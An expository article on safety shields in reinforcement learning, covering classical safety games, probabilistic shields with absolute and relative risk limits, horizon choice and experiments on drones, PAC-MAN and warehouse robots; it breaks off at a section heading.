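# Probabilistic, performance and timed shields in reinforcement learning

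## How a safety shield works

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that checks an agent's actions and blocks or replaces those that could lead to harm. Before training starts, engineers compute the shield from a model of the environment and a precise statement of what must never happen. It stays in place during training and after deployment.

Shielding comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small correcting circuit to a design too complex to verify, such as a traffic-light controller that must never show green to both roads at a crossing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2018, applied the method to learning agents. Also in 2018, Fulton and Platzer independently published a related method based on a theorem prover.

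### Agents and Markov decision processes

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. To find out which actions earn the most reward, the agent has to try some whose effects it does not yet know, and a few of those will do damage. Designers can attach a penalty to damage, but the agent has to receive the penalty to learn from it, and even then it is not guaranteed to avoid damage in the future. When Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without a shield to cross slippery tiles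 beside a pool of lava, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action a in each state s, a probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a city grid, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. Cells 5A and 5B contain buildings, and the safety requirement is that the drone never enters a cell with a building. A southwest wind disturbs the drone's moves. If the drone flies north from 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability p, and the wind carries it to 5B with probability 1 − p.

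In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything that affects safety. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but cannot avoid a crash at high speed. If the state records only the car's position, it is the same in both cases.

### From probabilities to a safety game

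A classical shield guarantees that the system never reaches a bad state, whatever the environment does, so the size of p is irrelevant as long as the wind can carry the drone into the building at all. The shield's builder therefore removes the probabilities from the MDP and keeps only the set T(s, a) of states that can follow each state s and action a. An opponent then picks the next state from that set. When the drone flies north from 4A, the opponent decides whether it ends up in 4B or 5B.

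The result is a safety game, a two-player game in which the agent tries to avoid bad states forever and the wind is treated as an opponent trying to force it into one. A strategy that wins against this opponent keeps the agent safe however the wind behaves. Solving the game also requires no estimate of p, which helps when data are scarce.

Some cells without a building in them are already lost, and an algorithm finds them by working backwards from the collisions:

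1. Put all the bad states into a set D, the dangerous states.
2. Look at each state outside D. If every action available there has at least one possible outcome in D, add the state to D.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing.

In the fragment of the grid that Könighofer and colleagues analyse, the drone in 4A can fly north or east. It may end up in 5B if it flies north, and in 5A or 5B if it flies east, so 4A joins D in the first pass. From 3A, flying north leads to 3B or 4B, and flying east leads to 4A or 4B. If the building continues north into 5C, 4B also joins D in the first pass, for the same reason as 4A. 3A then joins in the second pass, because the wind can push the drone into 4B whichever way it flies. If 5C and everything north of it is open sky instead, 4B is safe, and so is 3A, since the drone can fly north from there without danger. Flying east from 3A is still unsafe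 because the drone may end up in 4A.

The number of states is finite and D only grows, so the procedure must stop. It takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The states that remain outside D form the winning region W, from which the agent can avoid bad states whatever the environment does. The shield allows action a in state s exactly when every state in T(s, a) lies in W.

The same scheme works for requirements that span several steps. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer translates the three-second rule into a small automaton that counts steps and combines it with the model of the tank, so that each of the resulting game's 602 states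 records both the water level and how recently the valve moved. Solving the game gives a shield that blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit the specification doesn't state. The limit is needed because three seconds of full inflow from 94 litres would fill the tank.

The game can leave out much of the environment. The drone's destination and the air temperature do not affect collisions, so the shield's model can omit them, and it may be far smaller than the model the agent would need to plan its deliveries. The game may include events that could never happen in the real environment, but it must include every event that could. If something happens that the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds.

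### Attaching the shield to a learning algorithm

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. Software usually implements this as action masking, in which the shield marks every action as allowed or forbidden at each step and the learning algorithm picks only among the allowed ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculations. An algorithm that learns a probability for each action sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest. If the drone's policy gives north 0.5, east 0.3 and west 0.2, and east is forbidden, north rises to about 0.71 and west to about 0.29. An algorithm that learns a value for each action uses the best value among the allowed actions only, both when it acts and when it updates its estimates. The learning algorithm must be able to accept a mask, and several common ones,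 including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that can.

A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed. Because the shield sits outside the agent, as a wrapper around the environment, it works with any learning algorithm and even with a policy that no longer learns. It needs a rule for choosing the replacement, which can be a fixed manoeuvre such as braking or the allowed action most similar to the agent's choice. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

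When a shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm must credit the reward to either the chosen action or the executed one. Suppose the drone in 3A chooses east, the shield substitutes north, and the flight earns a reward. If the algorithm credits that reward to east, it learns something false about flying east. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, here north. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. On-policy algorithms expect data from the current policy, so for them it may be better to record the original choice. This is reasonable under a permanent shield, because choosing east in 3A always results in flying north. But the agent then never learns to avoid east, so removing the shield after training would be dangerous.

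Another option is to penalize the agent whenever the shield intervenes, but results have been mixed. A penalty improved training in the pendulum and quadrotor tasks of Krasowski and colleagues. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that agents trained with penalties learned a suboptimal path, while an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best one. Both sets of tasks are small, so a designer probably has to test whether a penalty helps.

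The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield matters little for the theory. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that any post-shield yields a pre-shield that offers exactly the choices the post-shield would leave unchanged, and that a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once it has a rule for replacing the choices it doesn't allow.

### The two guarantees

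Heck and colleagues state the promise of a classical shield as two properties, which go back to the "correctness" and "minimum interference" of the early papers:

- Safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the policy that results from shielding it never reaches a bad state.
- Permissiveness: if a policy is already safe, the shield leaves every one of its choices alone.

Permissiveness is how much of the agent's behaviour a shield lets through unchanged, and the second property is its strongest form. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a shield can ensure safety by grounding the drone or permissiveness by doing nothing. A classical shield achieves both, which is more surprising because it checks only one action in one state, with no record of earlier risks and no information about what the agent intends to do next.

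The system starts in W, and every allowed action leads only to states in W, so by induction the system never leaves W, which contains no bad states. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, because step 2 adds to D any state in which every action might lead into D.

The shield is permissive because it never blocks an action that a safe policy would take. Suppose it blocks action a in state s. Then some possible outcome of a lies in D, say a state added in the third pass. From that state, every action has a possible outcome that entered D in an earlier pass, and repeating this argument leads to a bad state within three steps. Each of these outcomes has a positive probability in the original MDP. A policy that takes a in s therefore has some chance of reaching a bad state, however it acts afterwards, so it is not safe.

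The argument depends on the permitted risk being exactly zero. A policy is then unsafe if it can lead to even one forbidden outcome, so the shield can check each action separately, without adding up risks over time or across possible sequences of events.

Both guarantees hold only relative to the model. If the model marks a dangerous cell as harmless, the shield will let the drone fly into it. If the model is too coarse, the shield will block actions that are actually safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model, which may not be the agent's environment.

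### Learning under a fixed shield

Several standard learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any MDP, under suitable conditions. These proofs still apply with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. With a pre-shield, this MDP is the original one with some actions removed. A post-shield executes some action φ(s, a) when the agent picks a in s, so in the new MDP picking a in s leads to s′ with probability P(s, φ(s, a), s′) and earns the reward of φ(s, a).

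Alshiekh and colleagues attach two conditions to this argument. First, the shield must stay fixed during training, including the odds if it picks replacements at random. Pranger and Könighofer mention a fallback that executes the safe action the agent currently values most. The argument does not cover such a shield, because those values change as the agent learns. Second, the agent must be able to observe any memory the shield has. In the water tank, the shield counts how long the valve has been open to decide whether it may close. The environment would seem inconsistent to an agent that could not see this count.

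Safety filters are the counterpart of shields in control engineering, and work directly on continuous states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent converges to an optimal policy in the combined MDP, that policy, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy among those that never fail. The proof assumes that the filter blocks every unsafe action and no other, that training starts from safe states, that rewards are bounded, and that the reward function and dynamics don't change over time.

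The experiments used a simulated car on two tasks. One filter tested each action by simulating whether the car could still stop afterwards. It allowed no violations in five runs per task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without it.

The theorem concerns the end of training, not how fast the agent gets there. A shield often speeds up learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to ram it. The shielded agent never collided, and it converged in a fraction of the time that the unshielded one took. Alshiekh and colleagues saw no change in learning performance in the Atari game *Seaquest*. A restrictive shield can also slow learning, because it keeps the agent away from experience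 that might have helped it to generalise.

### What a classical shield cannot express

The first limitation of classical shields is that they cannot express an acceptable level of risk. A classical shield treats a gust that comes once in a million flights the same as one that comes every other minute. If the safety game lets the opponent cause sensor and actuator failures at any time, the agent can be left with hardly any allowed actions, or with no winning region at all. Leaving these failures out of the model is no better, because they do happen occasionally. Many designers would accept a collision probability below some small limit. To express such a limit, probabilistic shields restore the probabilities that the safety game discards.

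The safety game also cannot rank allowed behaviours by how well they perform, because it only sorts behaviour into allowed and forbidden. If a traffic-light controller is about to show green to both roads, the shield can change the output to green for the highway only, green for the farm road only, or red for both. All three are safe, but repeating red for both forever lets nobody through. A long queue is undesirable, but it isn't a state the system must never enter. Performance shields weigh such queues against the drawback of overruling a controller that may have had good reasons for its choice.

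Finally, a classical shield measures time only in steps. The three seconds in the water tank are three moves of the game, which works because the model assumes that everything happens at whole seconds. It can't represent a valve that takes 0.4 seconds to respond, because the response falls between two moves. Steps of a tenth of a second would capture the delay, but the counter would have to run to thirty instead of three, which makes the game larger. Timed shields instead use models with real-valued clocks, and enforce when an action happens as well as which action it is.

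## Probabilistic shields that limit the risk of each action

Suppose a drone's motors ignore a command about once in a thousand steps. In a safety game, the opponent may choose a failure at every step, leaving the drone to drift with the wind. The algorithm then marks a state as dangerous if the drone could drift from it into a building, although even three failures in a row have a probability of only one in a billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a drone may likewise be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that fly very irregularly.

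A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities in the MDP to calculate how risky each action is, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit.

### Computing the minimal risk

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which is not known in advance. Probabilistic shields usually assume that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. They therefore use the minimal risk, which is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from a given state, over all ways of acting. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) introduced these shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* and also considered the opposite assumption, that the agent makes the worst choice at every later step. A limit on the risk calculated this way would hold whatever the agent did, but it can leave some states with no allowed action and may restrict the agent too much.

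The shield counts risk over a horizon, a fixed number h of future steps. Write m(s, h) for the minimal risk of state s over the next h steps, and r(s, a, h) for the risk of taking action a in s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Four rules determine both:

- If s is a bad state, m(s, h) = 1 for every h.
- If s is not a bad state, m(s, 0) = 0, because no steps remain in which anything could go wrong.
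- For h of at least 1, r(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′, h − 1), where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.
- If s is not a bad state and h is at least 1, m(s, h) is the smallest r(s, a, h) over the available actions a.

In the example of the drone on the city grid, the building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and everything else is open sky. The drone can fly north or east, and each move goes as planned with probability 0.95. Otherwise, the southwest wind also pushes the drone one cell east when it flies north, or one cell north when it flies east.

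The calculation starts with the cells where the drone is nearly past the building. From 4C, flying north leads to 4D or 5D, which are both open, so the minimal risk in 4C is 0. The minimal risk in 3B is also 0, because flying north leads to 3C or 4C. From 4B, flying north leads to 4C with probability 0.95 and into the building at 5C with probability 0.05. Flying east from 4B always ends in the building, so the minimal risk in 4B is 0.05.

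In 4A, flying east again leads to a certain crash. Flying north has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, since the drone probably reaches 4B but may be blown into 5B. In 3A, flying north leads to 3B or 4B, with a risk of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Flying east leads to 4A or 4B, with a risk of 0.95 × 0.0975 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0951.

All these figures can be calculated with a horizon of three steps. A classical shield only classifies 3A as unsafe. The recursion also gives the size of the risk, which for a careful drone in 3A is just one crash in 400 flights, and it shows that flying east is almost forty times as risky as flying north.

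The recursion is a dynamic program that computes the values for one step, uses them to compute the values for two steps, and continues up to h. Its running time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. With a million states, four actions and a horizon of 20, it evaluates 80 million sums, each over the few possible next states. In practice, probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute these probabilities. If an exact computation takes too long, the shield can use upper bounds on the risk instead, but it then blocks some actions whose true risk is within the limit.

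### Absolute and relative limits

The simplest rule sets an absolute limit ε, and the shield allows action a in state s if r(s, a, h) ≤ ε. Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi whose collision probability should stay below 0.5%. No algorithm can derive the limit from the model, and in the workflow that Pranger and Könighofer describe, the user supplies it with the safety property. With ε = 0, the shield allows only actions after which the agent can avoid bad states with certainty for the whole horizon.

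A relative limit compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Jansen and colleagues use a multiplicative rule that allows action a if δ · r(s, a, h) ≤ m(s, h), where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. The additive rule allows a if r(s, a, h) ≤ m(s, h) + κ, so its risk may exceed the minimum by at most κ.

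The table applies all three rules to the drone, with a horizon of three steps.

| Cell | Risk of north | Risk of east | Absolute, ε = 0.05 | Multiplicative, δ = 0.5 | Additive, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0 | 0.0475 | north, east | north | north, east |
| 3A | 0.0025 | 0.0951 | north | north | north |
| 4B | 0.05 | 1 | north | north | north |
| 4A | 0.0975 | 1 | none | north | north |

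In 4A, the absolute limit allows the drone no action, while both relative rules keep the safest one. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action carries a large risk, but one is still safer than the others.

A serious weakness of the multiplicative rule is that it blocks every risky action wherever a risk-free one exists, even if the risk is one in a billion and δ is tiny. In 3B, for example, flying north is free of risk, so m = 0 and the rule allows an action only if δ · r(s, a, h) ≤ 0. For any δ above 0, only an action with zero risk satisfies this. If the horizon is unlimited and the agent starts in a state with a risk-free action, every allowed action leads to another such state, so the shield behaves like a classical shield.

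Heck and colleagues found this in tests on a slippery corridor beside a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a power management task. In all four, the agent could avoid bad states with certainty, and the multiplicative shield allowed no risky choice, whatever the value of δ.

The additive rule lets the drone fly east from 3B, but Heck and colleagues found that it often blocked either as much as a classical shield or nothing. In the corridor, with the acceptable risk set at 5% or 10%, it allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent trained purely for reward, the same share as the classical shield. At 20% it allowed 73.5% of them, and the agent was as likely to fall into the pit as without a shield. In the power management task it allowed everything even at 1%. A likely reason is that many small risks each stay within κ, and the rule doesn't track how many the agent has already taken.

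Relative rules can also be too lenient. If the safest action in some state has a risk of 0.4, the multiplicative rule with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 0.8. An absolute limit avoids this but sometimes allows no action. None of the three rules bounds the total risk of a whole flight, because each checks one action at a time.

A designer can change the limit without recomputing anything, because the shield only compares stored risks with it. Jansen and colleagues lowered δ when their agent stopped making progress and restored it once progress resumed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests also tightening the limit when the agent learns behaviour that takes it close to unsafe regions. However, the convergence proof for shielded learning does not cover a limit that changes during training.

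### Choosing the horizon

A longer horizon includes more distant dangers, but it also accumulates small unavoidable risks. If every step carries a risk of 0.001 however the agent acts, the risk over h steps is 1 − 0.999^h. This is about 2% over 20 steps, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000, and it tends to 1 as h grows without limit.

Under an infinite horizon, the agent's risk is below 1 only if it has some chance of reaching the winning region, where it can stay safe forever. An infinite-horizon shield with ε = 0.05 therefore allows only actions after which the agent can still reach the winning region with a probability of at least 95%. This is nearly as strict as a classical shield, which requires certainty. If the winning region is empty, as it may be when a sensor can fail at any time, every action has a risk of 1. An absolute limit then blocks every action, while a relative limit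 blocks none because they are all equally risky.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a finite horizon with a practical meaning, such as the mission length, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. Jansen and colleagues add that model errors accumulate over long horizons, so the computed risks become less reliable.

If the horizon is too short, the shield lets the agent enter situations that it can no longer leave at low risk. Suppose the drone is again in 3A and ε = 0.05. Over one step, flying east has no risk, since neither 4A nor 4B contains a building. Over two steps the risk is 0.05, so the shield still allows it. The risk exceeds ε only over three steps, where it is 0.0951. A shield with a two-step horizon therefore lets the drone fly to 4A, where even the safest action has a risk of 0.0975.

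*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by varying the horizon from 6 to 200 steps in five small environments. The shields used a 5% limit and worked with estimated probabilities, so the horizon was not the only source of error.

In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may lead to an unsafe state. With horizons of up to 75 steps, 40.1% of the trained agents' episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, none were, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

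The change was more gradual in an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% with a horizon of 6 to 13.2% with 50, 4.0% with 100 and 1.5% with 200, while the reward dropped from 24.61 to 1.24. The horizon made little difference to safety in the other three environments. In one of them, where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the share of unsafe episodes was 8.2% or 8.3% at every horizon tested. The right horizon seems to depend mostly on how long a bad decision takes to cause harm, so a value that works in one task may not work in another.

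### When no action meets the limit

Unlike a classical shield, a shield with an absolute limit can let the agent reach a state where every action is too risky, even with a long horizon. This can happen because an action's risk is an average over its possible outcomes. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to a state where every action has a risk of at least 0.5, and is otherwise harmless, its risk is only 0.005. A shield with ε = 0.05 allows it, although every action in that state far exceeds the limit.

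The shield therefore needs a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions a fixed action, such as braking or landing, and a rule that allows only the safest action. In 4A, the second would make the drone fly north.

Allowing only the safest action can be needlessly restrictive, since several actions may be almost equally safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead allows every action whose risk is within κ of the risk of the action closest to the limit. This amounts to an absolute limit in states where some action meets it and an additive limit in all other states. Brorholt and colleagues adopted this method and set κ to 0.01.

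The choice of fallback can matter a lot. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft task, the shield used the fallback most of the time, so κ determined which actions the agent could take more often than the 5% limit did.

### Leaving out what does not affect safety

The recursion is fast for each state, but realistic environments have far too many states. As with a classical shield, the model can omit whatever matters only for the reward. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. A model of the full game must record which dots remain, and each dot doubles the number of states. Collisions depend only on where the player and the ghosts are, so the shield's model can leave out the dots. For one maze, Jansen and colleagues reduced the model this way from about 10^50 states to about 10^12.

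The model still needs probabilities for the ghosts' moves. Jansen and colleagues estimated them by watching each ghost in small mazes. They counted how often it took each turn when the player was, for example, near and to the north, and divided by its total number of turns in that situation. Because the counts depend on the player's relative position and not on the exact cell, the same ghost model works in larger mazes.

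Even 10^12 states are too many to analyse at once. A relative limit makes it possible to divide the work because it never removes the safest action. The shield therefore doesn't change the minimal risk of any state, and the program can compute the shield for one state without knowing which actions the shield will block in others. For each position, the program needs only the states that the player and ghosts can reach within the horizon, and it can leave out ghosts too far away to matter. Different processors can handle different positions.

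Jansen and colleagues also computed the risk from each ghost separately. If two ghosts pose risks r₁ and r₂ and move independently, the combined risk is r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂. This saves a lot of time but can understate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead to another.

### PAC-MAN and warehouse robots

The first experiments with these shields used a horizon of 10 steps and a multiplicative limit. In PAC-MAN, the player gained 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues reported averages over 300 training episodes:

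| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score, unshielded | Average score, shielded | Games won, unshielded | Games won, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it was much less help in winning against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep the player from being surrounded. In the largest maze, the shielded player collected many more dots before a ghost caught it, but it still never finished.

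Their other test put a forklift robot in a warehouse with narrow corridors, where it had to fetch packages and carry them to the exit without running into other robots. They computed the shield only for the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The robot completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings brought little further improvement, so a shield for a few critical places may be enough.

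Both comparisons favor the shield somewhat. The learning agents were simple reflex controllers that used three to five features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest dot, and 300 episodes gave them little time to learn to avoid collisions on their own. The experiments show that a shield helps a weak agent early in training, but they don't show how much it would help a strong one.

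### Computing the shield during operation

A shield computed in advance covers every state, including the many that the agent will never visit. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute it during operation instead, for the next decision only. Their method suits agents that do not decide at every step. A robot that enters a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end, and the shield can use that time:

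1. When the agent enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP from the current positions of all the robots or players. It covers the time until the agent reaches the next junction and h further turns.
2. For each corridor the agent could take at the junction, the program computes the minimal risk, averaged over the positions that the others may have reached by then.
3. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one, using the multiplicative rule.

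If another player makes a decision in the meantime, the program can repeat the second step with one less uncertainty. In one of their examples, both corridors ahead carry some risk at first, and the risks change once the opponent turns right.

They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake towards five apples of its own colour and loses by colliding. With horizons of up to 17 turns, each of 200 computations took less than a second on a laptop. With a horizon of 20, a computation took under a second on average and about three seconds at worst. With horizons close to 30, the average was over ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. That is too slow for *Snake* but may be acceptable in a factory, where a single task can last several minutes.

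The online method's computing time grew exponentially with the horizon. The recursion itself is linear in the horizon, but the method builds its MDP afresh, and every extra turn multiplies the situations the players can reach. A shield computed in advance works on a fixed set of states, so each extra step adds only one more pass over them. The size of the whole environment hardly affects the online method's computing time. Longer snakes allow exponentially more configurations of the game, but increasing their length from 10 to 15 slowed the computation only slightly.

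With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost a game to a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, against 54% for an unshielded agent. However, the unshielded agent's only information was the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake. Most of the gap may therefore come from information that the shield had and the agent lacked.

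### The drone demonstration of 2025

More recently, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested absolute limits with a modern learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization with action masking. A drone had to deliver a package on a grid without hitting a building. Each cell had its own wind direction, and with a probability of 5% the wind pushed the drone one way or another off course. The test used pre-shields with a horizon of 20 steps and limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The program that computed them, described in *TEMPEST* (2021), extends the model checker Storm and can also produce post-shields.

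Because a gust has a probability of 5%, a move has a risk of at least 0.05 if a single gust could blow the drone into a building. A limit of 0.03 rules out such moves but allows those that would take two gusts to end in a crash, which have a risk of about 0.0025. A limit of 0.05 also allows a move that could end in a crash after one gust, if the rest of the route carries no risk. A limit of 0 rules out any move that could end in a crash within 20 steps.

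The unshielded drone learned the shortest route, a narrow passage close to the buildings. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, the shielded drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way around them and earned a lower final reward. The lower the limit, the fewer crashes occurred during training. The two shields that allowed some risk also led to faster learning and a higher reward than either the strictest shield or no shield.

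A shield that tolerated a small risk restored most of the freedom to choose actions that the strictest shield took away, and it still kept the agent from spending episodes on routes with little chance of success. The test used a single small map with exactly known wind probabilities, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

### Probabilistic logic shields

Probabilistic logic shields make unsafe actions less likely rather than blocking every action above a risk limit. They multiply the agent's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1: π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s), where the sum runs over all actions b. Wen-Chi Yang, who developed the method with colleagues, explains it in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023) with a self-driving car that accelerates with probability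 0.5. The sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Averaged over all five of the car's actions, the policy is safe with probability 0.592, so the shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.28 × 0.5 / 0.592, or about 0.24. A shield with an absolute risk limit of 20% would forbid accelerating. The logic shield needs only safety rules and sensor readings, with no model of how the environment moves from state to state, but it typically considers only the next step or the next few. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend it to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, by learning from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to stay safe until it ends.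 When they learned these estimates before training the policy, the agent committed almost no violations on the larger of their two maps.

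## Why a limit on each action does not limit the total risk

A designer who sets a limit of 10% on each action probably wants a drone that crashes on at most 10% of its flights. The per-action limits described so far don't ensure this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that, even under their shield, a sequence of bad choices can lead to a bad state with high probability. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) also note that Jansen and colleagues' method gives no formal guarantee for the policy as a whole. Their own shield tracks how much risk the agent may still take.

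### A risk that is acceptable once

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment that also applies to the delivery drone. Suppose the drone must pass four blocks of buildings in a row. At each block it can take a careful route with no risk, or a shortcut with a 0.1 probability of crashing. The probability of a crash over the whole flight must not exceed 0.1. One shortcut reaches this limit, and two give a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the drone may take at most one.

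The drone has passed the first block and now wants to take the shortcut at the second. The shield could follow any of three rules:

- Always allow the shortcut, because the drone can still be careful at the remaining blocks.
- Allow the shortcut only if the drone has not taken one before.
- Never allow the shortcut.

A per-action limit of 0.1 always allows the shortcut, because at every block the shortcut followed by careful flying has a risk of exactly 0.1, whatever the drone did earlier. A drone that takes all four shortcuts therefore crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which is more than three times the bound. With 20 blocks, the probability would be about 0.88.

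*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless adopts this rule because it follows the principle of a classical shield, which allows an action if the agent can still meet the specification afterwards. That works when the permitted risk is zero, but when each action may carry some risk, the drone in effect gets a new risk allowance at every block.

Allowing each drone only one shortcut keeps the total risk at 0.1. A drone that has survived its first shortcut may not take another, even though the next one is no more dangerous for it than for a drone that has taken none, because the bound covers all flights from launch. If 1,000 drones take the first shortcut, about 100 crash, which is as many as the bound permits. If the 900 survivors then take a second shortcut, about 90 more crash.

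This rule resembles an older approach called permissive policies. A permissive policy gives the agent a set of allowed actions in each state, and the agent meets the bound whichever of them it takes. If the sets depend only on the current state, they can include the shortcut at just one of the four blocks, because the state doesn't record whether the drone has already taken a shortcut.

Such sets are also hard to compute. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two decisions, two actions for each, and a risk bound of 0.3. Three of the four combinations are safe, and the fourth has a risk of 0.36. Every action belongs to at least one safe combination, but a permissive policy that allows every action also allows the unsafe combination. The number of combinations to rule out can grow exponentially in larger models. Another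 example in the paper has at least 184,756 such combinations with 20 decisions. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) proved that finding the least restrictive permissive policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Never allowing the shortcut is safe, but it leaves the permitted risk unused. Jansen and colleagues considered a shield that assumes the worst choice at every later step. At the first block, this shield would assign the careful route a risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, because it assumes the drone will take the other three shortcuts. With a limit of 0.1, it would forbid the careful route, even though a drone that always flies carefully never crashes.

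Per-action limits can bound the total risk if they are small enough. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses limits that add up to no more than the bound on total risk. With a bound of 0.1 and four blocks, each limit could be 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. This also rules out every shortcut but still allows the careful route.

### Shields with a memory

A shield that receives only the current state cannot detect whether the drone has already taken a shortcut. Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that receive the whole history of the flight, including the states the drone has visited, the actions it has taken and the choices that produced them. A choice gives a probability to each available action, so a drone that takes each of two routes with equal probability makes a different choice from one that always takes the first. Given the history and the agent's next choice, the shield either allows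 the choice unchanged or restricts it to the safest actions.

Heck and colleagues then extend the two guarantees of a classical shield to a bound ν on the total risk. They count a policy as safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most ν. Strong safety means that every shielded policy is safe, and strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes a policy that is already safe.

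On the route with four blocks, a shield that allows only one shortcut keeps the drone safe without restricting any safe policy, provided that the drone doesn't choose at random. The shield blocks any attempt to take a second shortcut, and no safe policy makes such an attempt. Remembering earlier shortcuts is enough in this thought experiment only because the route has no branches. Wherever the drone is, the shield has recorded every earlier decision that contributes to the total risk.

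### Why no shield can guarantee both

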